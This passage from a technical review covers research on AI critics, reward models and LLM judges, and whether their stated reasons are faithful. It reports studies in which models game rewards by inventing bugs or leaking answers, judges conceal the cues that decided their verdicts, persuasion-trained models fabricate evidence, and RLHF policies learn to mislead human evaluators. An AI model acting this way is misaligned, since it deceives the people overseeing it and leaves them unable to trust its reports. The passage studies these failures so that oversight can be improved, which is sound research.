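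CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary problem or a trivial complaint. Models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. A critic rewarded only for the bugs it finds could therefore increase its reward by listing more suspected bugs.

The researchers controlled this trade-off with a search. For each piece of code, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

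reward-model score + w × number of comments.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with four comments scores 0.7. If each comment adds a bonus w of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, and the shorter critique ranks higher. If w is 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.5, and the longer one ranks higher. Raising w produces critiques that identify more bugs but also contain more false alarms.

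CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent problems than ChatGPT but many more than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, often because they deleted its comments. The researchers could not say which balance between catching real bugs and reporting false ones was best for training, because they didn't train policy models on the resulting data.

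### Critiques as input to a reward model

A critique can also help an overseer that outputs only a number. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, had a language model criticize each response separately, then trained a scalar reward model to read the response and its critique together. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with two additions:

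−log σ(r(x, y_chosen + c_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected + c_rejected) − m).

Here c is the critique, which follows the response in the text, and m is a margin that is larger when the annotator's preference was stronger. The researchers used 5,000 preference pairs and the same critic in training and testing. The table shows accuracy on two parts of RewardBench.

| Reward model built on | Source of critiques | Safety | Reasoning |
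|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | None | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| | Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 38.8% | 43.1% |
| | Command R+, 103 billion | 60.3% | 69.9% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 62.7% | 75.0% |
| Command R, 35 billion | None | 75.1% | 90.3% |
| | Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 65.0% | 74.5% |
| | Command R+, 103 billion | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 74.1% | 87.1% |

Strong critiques greatly improved the small model's results on reasoning, while weak ones pushed its accuracy below chance on both tests. One would expect this if the reward model had learned to measure how favorable a critique was instead of examining the response. Its accuracy would then depend on whether the critic was right.

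Critiques lowered both scores for the model built on Command R, which its developers had already trained on many human preferences. They did improve its accuracy on a set of trick questions, from 73.9% to 82.5% with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. The benefit also shrank with more training data. For a 35-billion-parameter model without that earlier preference training, 5,000 pairs with Command R+ critiques worked about as well as 90,000 pairs without critiques, but at 200,000 pairs the critiques made little difference.

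Ye and colleagues argue that the reward models learned more than the critic's judgments. As evidence, they had Command R+ score the responses directly, and it was right on 6.7% of the reasoning pairs, or 36.9% when it wrote a critique first. Both results are below the 50% expected from random guessing, probably because Command R+ gave both responses in many pairs the same score out of 10, which counted as a failure. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the reward models could find flaws that the critic had missed.

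In this design, another model must still supply critiques after training. Critique-out-Loud (2024) instead trains the reward model to write a critique before giving its score, using a stronger model's critiques as examples. *MM-RLHF* (2025) does much the same with human annotations for models that handle images as well as text. Its scoring component receives reference critiques during training but the model's own critiques afterward, so it may learn to rely on critiques more than it should.

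Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, removed the need for a stronger teacher. Their method, Critic-RM, has a model write several critiques of each response, each with a score from 1 to 10. It keeps a preference pair only if the chosen response has the higher average score. The same model then merges the critiques into summaries or grades them and keeps the best. The training loss combines two parts:

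λ × (critique-writing loss) + (1 − λ) × (reward loss).

Critic-RM keeps the weight λ on the critique-writing loss at 1 until the final pass through the data, then gradually lowers it, because critique writing benefits from repeated passes while reward models tend to overfit after more than one. Critic-RM was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and language-model judges.

The first filter, like the verdict filter on the math checks, can keep a pair even if every critique misses the real flaw. The later grading step may remove such critiques, but it relies on the judgment of the same model that wrote them.

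### Rewarding the revision

Since critiques are supposed to help someone improve an answer, a more direct reward is whether the answer improves. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested this with a policy model that answers a math problem, reads a critique and writes a revised answer. Only the critic learns. They compared three rewards:

| Reward | Wrong answer fixed | Right answer kept | Right answer spoiled | Wrong answer not fixed |
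|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the revision | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Correction bonus | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

With the first two rewards, the critic became too cautious, protecting right answers but fixing few wrong ones. With the correction bonus, it became too aggressive, fixing more wrong answers but putting right ones at risk. In all three cases, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

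Comparing expected rewards helps explain the pattern. Suppose an objection fixes a wrong answer as often as it spoils a right one, and approval leaves the answer unchanged. Under the first reward, objecting raises the expected reward only if the answer is more likely to be wrong than right. The same is true of the second, because the critic can't affect the original answer's score. With the correction bonus, keeping a right answer earns so little that objecting is better whenever the chance of an error exceeds one in six. The policy got about 66% of these problems right on its own, so a critic that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would do best to approve everything under the first two rewards and object to everything under the correction bonus.

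Xi and colleagues addressed this by training the critic in two stages. The first rewards only correct judgments of the original answer. The second rewards correct revisions, adds a smaller reward for correct judgments, and penalizes the critic for drifting far from its first-stage behavior. The table shows results on MATH with 3-billion-parameter Qwen models.

| Critic training | Correct judgments | Policy accuracy after revision |
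|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 36.9% |
| Imitation | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| First stage only | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Second stage only | 79.7% | 47.6% |
| Both, with nothing in the second stage to protect judgment | 77.7% | 47.3% |
| Both | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The first stage improved judgments by 12.2 points over imitation, but improved revised answers by only 1.7 points. Removing the protection for judgment in the second stage lowered judgment by 5.1 points and final accuracy by 1.3. Telling good answers from bad (discrimination) and helping to fix them are therefore related skills, but a critic can improve a lot at one and only a little at the other. Each stage ran for 500 steps, so the critics with only one stage may also have had less training.

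RefCritic combines the two abilities differently. The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct judgment. It gets a second reward, equal to the fraction of revised answers that are correct, only if the original answer was wrong and the critic recognized this. For example, if three of eight revisions succeed, the total is 1.375. Tang and colleagues measured how much the second reward adds for the Qwen2.5 critic, and the table shows policy accuracy after revision.

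| Critic training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then judgment reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then more training with judgment reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Or more training with both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

With the same amount of training, the revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points. Most of the improvement over imitation came from rewarding judgments alone, which is surprising because such rewards often made chat judges' reasons worse. This may be because competition math rewards careful checking. This critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during reinforcement learning. For the stronger R1-Qwen critic, adding the revision reward raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered it on the other two tests.

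A critic that works through a problem can also put the answer in its critique. The policy then copies the answer, and the critic earns the full revision reward without identifying a flaw. Tang and colleagues screened their imitation data for leaked answers, but their reward formula doesn't penalize leaks.

Most open-ended tasks have no answer to check. For these tasks, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a critic according to how often a judge prefers responses revised using its critique to the original. Ties count as half. If three of five revisions are better, one is equal and one is worse, the critique earns 0.7. The paper compares this method with training critics on a judge's preferences between the critiques themselves, using the same judge model for both.

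Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 critic on revisions led to more accurate revised answers than training it on critique preferences. On GSM8K, revised answers were correct 58.1% of the time before critic training, 60.8% after training on critique preferences and 71.0% after training on revisions. On MATH, the figures were 25.4%, 21.9% and 32.3%. People who compared the two trained critics preferred the revision-trained critic's critiques 38.0% of the time and the preference-trained critic's 29.5% of the time, with the rest tied. The gap was wider for the resulting revisions, at 47.5% to 27.0%.

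In dialogue, people preferred the critiques from the critic trained on critique preferences. It tended to write fuller analyses but vaguer suggestions, and it sometimes criticized the wrong thing. Rewarding critiques that look good can therefore teach a critic to appear thorough.

Rewarding preferred revisions has its own weakness, because a critic can learn to suggest whatever changes the judge likes. Across the five tasks, GPT-4 already favored revisions written without a critique, giving them an average preference score of 72.6 out of 100. Training on revisions also improved math results, so its benefits went beyond the judge's preferences, although some of those gains could again come from critics that supplied answers.

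### When criticism makes a right answer wrong

The effect of a critique also depends on the model that reads it. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained the model that answers rather than the critic. After its first answer, the model received a standard message that challenged the answer, asked the model to check it, or expressed approval. The messages contained no information about the problem.

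Even Qwen3-max, a large model, lost accuracy on biomedical questions in this test, falling from 51.2% to 48.8%. It corrected 8 wrong answers (4.7% of the total) but made 12 right answers wrong (7.0% of the total, or about one in seven of those that had been right). The net loss was only four questions.

The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Rewarding it only for a correct final answer made it more likely to change answers but did not improve its choice of when to change them. They then based the reward on both the initial and final answers: 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for remaining wrong and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows averages over three science benchmarks. Each row after the final-answer reward adds to the setup in the row before it.

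| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward for the change | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| Adjusted weights for each kind of change | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| More training weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| A separate model to settle the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

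The change-based reward mostly separated useful corrections from harmful ones. But the complete system, which includes the separate model in the last row, spoiled more right answers than the untrained model did. It was more accurate overall because it also corrected many more wrong answers. A smaller version behaved similarly on the biomedical questions, where corrections rose from zero to 18.0% and spoiled answers from 1.2% to 7.0%.

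A reward based on revisions depends partly on how readily the policy changes its answers. If the policy changes its answer after any objection, even a mild, mistaken critique can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If it rarely changes its answer, a precise critique may receive no reward. A critic trained this way learns what works on the policy it was trained with, and its critiques may work less well on other readers.

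A critic can help a model stronger than itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 40.0% of 60 AIME problems. Its critiques raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same problems from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

Bad critiques could still lower a model's success rate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a larger model found the right answer in at least one of four attempts 74.8% of the time without critiques. The researchers then reused one critique for all four attempts. The success rate rose to 80.3% when they chose a critique that had previously fixed a wrong answer, if there was one, and fell to 68.2% when they chose one that had made a right answer wrong.

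For training, Jin and colleagues keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful. The second check is needed because the model may have fixed its own mistake after reading a vague critique that didn't help. Their AIME comparison doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't include revisions made without a critique. The 2022 OpenAI study included such revisions, and critiques seemed to improve on them only when the model wrote several critiques and selected the one it rated most helpful. Selecting the best of eight uncritiqued revisions may have worked even better.

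## Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

An overseer can describe a real flaw in a response without having used that flaw to reach its verdict. A stated reason can be true, match the reasons experts give, and be what produced the verdict, but none of these guarantees the others. Here are four possible judgments of the bridge summaries.

| How the judge decides | Reason it gives | True? | Matches the annotator's? | Produced the verdict? |
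|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the dates and picks A | B has the wrong date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Picks A because it is shorter | B has the wrong date | Yes | Yes | No |
| Picks A because it opens with the closure | A opens with the closure | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misreads the article and picks B | A has the wrong date | No | No | Yes |

The hypothetical judge in the second row picks whichever response has fewer words. It has also learned what experts write about such pairs, so it finds the wrong date in B and gives that as its reason. Whenever the shorter response is better, this judge has perfect reason agreement and would earn the full gated reward that Wang and colleagues used. Its faithfulness is zero, because it would still pick A if someone gave A the wrong date, corrected B's and dropped the word limit from the request.

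Real judges may partly resemble this one. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse response looks better. The verdicts matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time. A small classifier that read the judges' internal activations predicted the labels with 84.6% accuracy, or 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The judges' activations therefore contained information about which response was better, but that information did not decide the verdicts. Because the classifier had learned from human labels, its success doesn't show that the judges could have put this information into words. Mukherjee and Sitaram also located internal pathways that carry length and position bias, and could switch them off.

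### Adding a cue

One causal test is to add information that should not affect the verdict, such as a label on each response, and then swap the labels. If the verdict changes, the labels caused the change, and stated reasons that never mention them omit something that affected the verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this test on six judges, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. In each pair, one response was labelled as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025. The shift in the table is how much more often, in percentage points, a judge picked the first response when it had the newer date. The other columns give the share of written reasons that mentioned the dates.

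| Judge | Factual: shift | Factual: mentions | Creative: shift | Creative: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the creative texts and never mentioned the dates. A judge needn't mention a date that made no difference, so even an honest judge's mention rate could be well below 100%. But GPT-4o's 30-point shift means that the dates decided at least 30 of the 100 factual pairs, yet it never mentioned the dates. Mentioning the dates didn't remove the bias, since Gemma and Qwen often did so and still shifted by more than 30 points.

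The required output put the choice before the reason, so the experiment tests how well a judge reports on a decision it has already made. It doesn't test whether reasoning written before a verdict would have guided that verdict.

A model's failure to mention a cue is also weaker evidence than it may seem that its stated reason is unfaithful. A two-sentence reason can truthfully give the main considerations and omit a date that decided a close case. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the model used it either, because the model may restate the hint in order to reject it. Real acknowledgments are also hard to detect. When the researchers checked one automatic grader against human annotations, only 36% of the acknowledgments it reported were genuine.

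Cues can still sway judges that are able to inspect the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that examine the record of another AI agent's work. Telling the judges that a problem was present shifted their verdicts far more than asking them to check for one. The effect was largest when the claim was attributed to a domain expert and smallest when it was attributed to an earlier AI judge. On four of five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did.

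Reasoning before the verdict seems to help a little. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that judges that reasoned first kept the same verdict in about 91% of bias tests, compared with about 85% for judges that didn't. But a judge that resists most cues can still omit from its stated reasons the ones that change its verdict.

### Two similar summaries with different labels

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) used labels to study explanations as well as verdicts. A language model wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same document. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties, so a judge with a strong preference was probably responding to the labels.

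Five judge models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared 1,000 pairs of summaries under several conditions. In the first, the summaries had no labels. In the second, called Truth, one was labeled "LLM" and the other "TradML", for a traditional program that extracts sentences. The "TradML" label was false despite the condition's name, because the same language model had written both summaries. The third condition swapped the labels, and the fourth used an official-looking badge that carried no information. In the last, the judge decided with the swapped labels and then saw the original ones.

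The researchers also compared three ways of judging. In the first, the judge gave a verdict and a brief explanation. In the second, it had to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the third, Proof-Before-Preference, it had to write notes on each criterion with quoted evidence. The judge could not change these notes afterward and had to base its scores and verdict on them alone. The table shows averages over the five judges.

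| Method | Ties, no labels | Ties, "Truth" labels | Picks the summary labeled "LLM", before → after adding labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 0% | 0% | 51% → 92% |
| Listed criteria | 76% | 14% | 14% → 79% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 89% | 89% | 5% → 6% |

Tapwal and colleagues measure this movement in two ways. The label-directed shift is the rise in the probability of the choice that the label favors. For Mistral's direct verdicts, that probability rose from 55% to 100%, a shift of 0.45. Label anchoring is that shift divided by the total increase in all outcomes that became more common, including ties. Mistral scored 1 because no other outcome increased. A judge that moved from 50.0% to 50.1% would also score 1, so the ratio means little without the size of the shift.

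To test whether explanations followed a false label, the researchers took pairs where swapping the labels had left the verdict unchanged. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checked whether it was closer to a description of the favored label or of the other one. About 43% of Mistral's explanations were closer to the favored label, compared with 25–35% of Llama's and 0–10% of the other three judges'. Explanations unrelated to either label could score about 50% on this measure, so even Mistral's figure is poor evidence that explanations followed the labels.

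A second measure tracks how much the explanations changed while the verdict stayed the same. By the paper's own formula, the reported values of 0.75 to 0.81 correspond to cosine similarities of −0.50 to −0.62, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. Values that far below zero are hard to believe for two explanations of the same choice.

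The clearest result on explanations comes from changing the style of one summary. When the researchers padded it with redundant text, 30–55% of the direct judges' explanations matched this cue, for instance by treating the extra length as useful detail. The share was 48–70% with listed criteria and 15–26% with Proof-Before-Preference. Giving the summary a more confident tone had similar effects.

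The verdicts under swapped labels can't be interpreted because the paper's definitions conflict. The direct judges picked the first summary 75–100% of the time, which the paper treats in one place as following the false labels and in another as resisting them. In the final condition, which is clearer, the direct judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts after the original labels appeared, compared with 5–22% for Proof-Before-Preference.

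Proof-Before-Preference achieved this stability mostly by declaring ties. That was usually the right answer here, but a judge that called every pair a tie would have done even better. Tapwal and colleagues also report that judges almost always preferred a language model's summary to a much worse extractive one. They don't specify the judging method, so it is unclear whether Proof-Before-Preference still picks the better summary when the difference is clear. Listing criteria failed, but that doesn't show that reasoning first is useless, because the printed prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation.

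The study covers only summarization and reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. It describes stability under irrelevant cues as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. For example, the length-counting judge would pass the label tests perfectly because it would ignore every label. But a judge that wrote "I prefer this summary because a language model wrote it" would fail them even though its explanation was entirely faithful.

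### Whether reasoning models report what moved them

Reasoning models might disclose more than ordinary models because they write so much before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but the test used only one kind of hint, a user's suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. Tapwal and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study that found low disclosure rates in reasoning models even when hints had clearly influenced the answers. Both results can be right, since reasoning models could disclose hints more often than ordinary models but still do so rarely.

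A model's reasoning can also differ from its later account of that reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a thought into a model's private reasoning to make it omit an item it usually included in its answer. The study then asked the model why the item was missing and classified the reply as disclosure, fabrication or evasion. As the title indicates, the inserted thoughts changed the answers, but the models would not admit it. A judge may likewise be guided by its private reasoning and then show users a short rationale that misreports it. Evidence about either text therefore can't establish that the other is faithful.

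### Cutting short or corrupting the reasoning

If reasoning produces a verdict, interrupting the reasoning should often change the verdict. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn this idea into a score called causal importance of reasoning:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T).

They stop the model after each of its T reasoning tokens and force it to answer. p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens, p_T is the probability after all T tokens, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

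If a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 before it writes anything and keeps it there, its CIR is zero. If it is undecided for the first three-quarters of its reasoning, then finds the wrong date and moves to 0.9, the divergence is 0.10 until then and its CIR is about 0.08 (using natural logarithms). A judge that starts undecided between two responses and never leans toward the one it finally rejects can't score above 0.22. A model answering an open question can approach 0.69, because its final answer may start with a probability near zero. Pairwise judges will therefore tend to look less dependent on their reasoning than models solving math problems, even when they aren't.

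A high score doesn't guarantee real reasoning either. A judge could write 200 words of filler, then "A is better", and give its verdict. Cutting off the last sentence would change the verdict, even though the filler had no effect on it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that, in experiments that corrupt a chain of reasoning, models may similarly follow the answer stated in the text instead of the steps that lead to it. One small Qwen model followed the stated answer 69% of the time with its own reasoning and 63% with reasoning written in advance, a difference that could be due to chance. *Why2Speak* (2026) adds a control that replaces the reasoning with neutral filler, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of having some text there.

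Corruption tests can also make a good judge look unfaithful. If someone changes "70 words" to "40 words" in its reasoning, a careful judge may recount the words and keep its verdict. A judge may also have two reasons that are each sufficient, such as B's date and B's length, so removing either one would leave the verdict unchanged.

The position of the corrupted text also matters. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) identified the point where a model's reasoning was already enough to reproduce its final answer. On competition math, corrupting 20% of the numbers before that point left gpt-oss-20b's answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the corrupted numbers came after it. The later text often included passages where the model appeared to question or recheck its answer. Similar passages in a judge's reasoning may therefore have almost no effect on its verdict, even though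 they look like deliberation.

*RFEval* (2026) also requires the reasoning and the answer to take the same position. Without this requirement, a model could pass even if its reasoning changed its answer in the wrong direction, for example if it argued for A and then picked B.

### Predicting verdicts on altered responses

Changing the responses themselves is a more direct way to catch the length-counting judge. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this for scalar reward models, with explanations that a separate system writes. If an explanation cites a feature, the researchers remove it from the higher-scoring response or add it to the lower-scoring one, then check whether the score moves as expected. For the bridge summaries, correcting B's date should raise its score if the date mattered.

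Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, came close to running the thought experiment on legal questions. They asked models whether a set of facts violated one article of the European Convention on Human Rights, then whether the same facts violated an unrelated article. They made similar changes to US Supreme Court cases, contracts and a test of legal precedents. The models named the right legal authority in 67–100% of their answers, but on the human rights and Supreme Court cases, changing the authority changed only 30–77% of verdicts. Rewording the human rights question changed 14–23% of verdicts, so some of the apparent sensitivity to the authority was general instability.

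A model can be right to keep the same verdict, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. In the test of precedents, the researchers replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text alone. At most 22% of the answers changed, but a good lawyer could often have reached the same answer from that text. Sadhu and colleagues also describe a stricter test, limited to cases where the correct answers under the two authorities differ. Any model that answers all of those correctly gets a perfect score, so this test partly measures accuracy.

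The same objection applies when an observer uses a judge's explanation to predict its verdict on an altered pair. If the judge is right 90% of the time, an observer who can find the better response will predict 90% of its verdicts without reading any explanation. The instructions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) therefore tell the predictor not to assume that the model will answer correctly. Researchers can also compare predictions made with and without the explanation, but when the judge is this accurate, the explanation can improve the observer's accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

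Even a gain over that baseline can mislead, because the predictor may be guessing more often without being much more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted another model's answers to altered questions and could decline to guess. In one condition, GPT-3.5's explanations raised the share of correct predictions from 44.5% to 58.6%. But GPT-4.1 also guessed on 76.4% of questions instead of 60.7%, and its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 73.3% to 76.8%. On questions that reversed an assumption in the original, the explanations again led to more guesses, but accuracy when it guessed fell slightly. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that rewriting explanations more fluently did not necessarily make a model's answers easier to predict.

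### Whether training on reasons makes judges more faithful

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a causal test that compares judges trained on reasons with otherwise similar judges trained only on verdicts. Existing comparisons measure accuracy, agreement with reference reasons, and policy quality.

*EnGRICH* makes such a comparison. Its judges trained on 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rewarded only for its verdicts averaged 65.9% accuracy on seven benchmarks. Adding rewards and guidance based on the critiques raised the average to 69.2%. The gain was 1.9 points on HelpSteer3, the source of the critiques, but 6.4 and about 5 points on two benchmarks that had supplied no training data.

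This pattern supports the idea that reasons help. A judge that writes down the decisive evidence first can base its verdict on it, and should then rely less on shortcuts that fail on new data. But the critique-based method also helped the judge revise some of its failed attempts, which the verdict-only method did not. Training could also have improved the judge's weights in a way that makes it more accurate on new data, even if the written reasons don't affect its verdicts when it is in use.

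Yu and colleagues provide the best causal evidence, though their models solved puzzles rather than judging responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of 40 tasks, rewarding only correct answers. On 19 of the tasks, the causal importance of the model's reasoning decreased. Where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and uninformative, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. On the other tasks, training with reasoning gave an 18-point advantage over training to answer directly. Rewarding answers therefore doesn't reliably make a model depend on its reasoning, especially when the model can succeed without reasoning.

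Imitating a small number of reasoning examples before reinforcement learning raised causal importance. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks where it was near zero and first trained the model to imitate o3-mini's reasoning, with the final answer section removed. After the same reinforcement learning, causal importance was about 0.05 with no examples, between 0.18 and 0.28 with two or eight, and about 0.4 with 64. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. Rewarding causal importance directly also raised it without lowering accuracy, although such a reward could encourage a model to delay its conclusion.

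Two further studies are closer to judging. *JPO* (2026) trained models to predict criminal sentences and changed facts that should legally affect the outcome. The pretrained model updated its prediction in 43% of cases, rising to 61% after training to imitate written reasons and 83% after further reinforcement learning. *JPO* did not test a model trained on the criminal sentences without reasons, so some of the improvement may reflect better legal prediction. When the teacher model that wrote the reasons could start from the known sentence and argue backward, the trained models were less accurate and less responsive to changed facts.

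Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, trained a judge on 35,612 written evaluations, compressed into short sequences of numerical vectors that the judge generates before its verdict. On 398 pairs, they changed one criterion in the rubric to favor a particular response. They then restored the original rubric but kept the vectors generated under the changed one. The judge's preference still moved toward the favored response, so the vectors influenced the verdict. But users can't read the vectors, and the test did not include a judge trained only on verdicts.

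Against this, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a grader that sees only text can't distinguish real reasoning from a justification added afterward. The length-counting judge and the careful judge write the same sentence about B's date, so both earn the same score from any reward for reason agreement. The ability to write good reasons can also develop separately from the ability to reach good verdicts, as it did when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons.

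Yu and colleagues' results suggest that which case is right will often depend on the task. Their eight tasks, such as rotating a matrix or counting bits, are hard to solve without working through the steps, so a model that learns those steps benefits from using them. Judging proofs or programs is similar. But if length already predicts 80% of the labels, as in the earlier worked example, a judge can do well without using its stated reasons, and learning to write better ones need not change that.

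## Whether written reasons make wrong verdicts more convincing

A judge's written reasons can persuade readers even when they had no effect on its verdict. If training rewards a judge whenever a user accepts its verdict, a judge that wrongly picks bridge summary B and praises its richer detail can receive as much reward as one that correctly picks A.

Most of the overseers described so far aren't rewarded for convincing a reader. A judge trained to match a label gets no reward for a wrong verdict, however convincing its reasons are. But if a meta-judge grades a judge's reasons without a reference, the judge can learn to convince the meta-judge. CriticGPT could likewise learn to convince the contractors whose ratings trained it.

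### Acceptance of right and wrong verdicts

Measuring persuasion takes two numbers: the share of right verdicts that a reader accepts, a_right, and the share of wrong ones, a_wrong. Both need measuring with and without the reasons. If a share q of all the verdicts are right, then

approval = q · a_right + (1 − q) · a_wrong

reader accuracy = q · a_right + (1 − q) · (1 − a_wrong).

Accepting more wrong verdicts raises approval and lowers accuracy. In this example, a reader sees 100 verdicts, of which 60 are right.

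| | Verdict only | Verdict with persuasive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted | 42 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 12 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Approval | 54% | 77% |
| Reader accuracy | 70% | 65% |

Overall accuracy can hide this problem because the effect of the reasons on it depends on how many verdicts are right. If 80 were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the reasons would raise the reader's accuracy from 70% to 75%, even though the reader would still accept more than twice as many wrong verdicts.

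Persuasive reasons also reduce a judge's incentive to be right. Under the approval formula, the gain from getting one more verdict in a hundred right depends on the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong verdicts. That gain is 0.40 points of expected approval without reasons, but only 0.20 with the persuasive reasons. Raising the acceptance rate for wrong verdicts by one percentage point adds 0.40 points in both cases.

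### Rewarding a change of mind

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade a reader, with no reward for honesty. Each game used a criminal trial from London's Old Bailey court. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A larger one played the juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's only rewards were the rise in that probability and a small bonus for correct formatting.

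When the juror started at 10%, the 8-billion-parameter prosecutor raised the probability by 37 points before training and by 86 points afterward. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per game to more than six. Logical appeals and some other honest tactics were also associated with larger changes in belief, so the reward favored any tactic that worked, not dishonesty in particular.

Some of the fabrications may have been unintentional, because the prosecutors became worse at recognizing their own false claims. But ignorance wasn't the main problem, because the prosecutors used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before even after Wei and colleagues trained them to spot fabrications almost perfectly. Penalizing each such tactic cut their number by more than half but made the prosecutors somewhat less persuasive. The prosecutor always sought a conviction, whatever the defendant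 had done, so the experiment can't show whether the juror's verdicts became less accurate.

### Human evaluators after training on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured accuracy with human readers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on a reward that approximates human ratings. One 7-billion-parameter policy answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program, and they earned more for correct decisions. They didn't know whether an output was produced before or after this training.

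For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's checks of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbot responses. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
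|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, checks of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct. In programming, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points, as would happen if evaluators accepted 14 more wrong programs per hundred outputs and no more right ones. With the first reading reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the increase.

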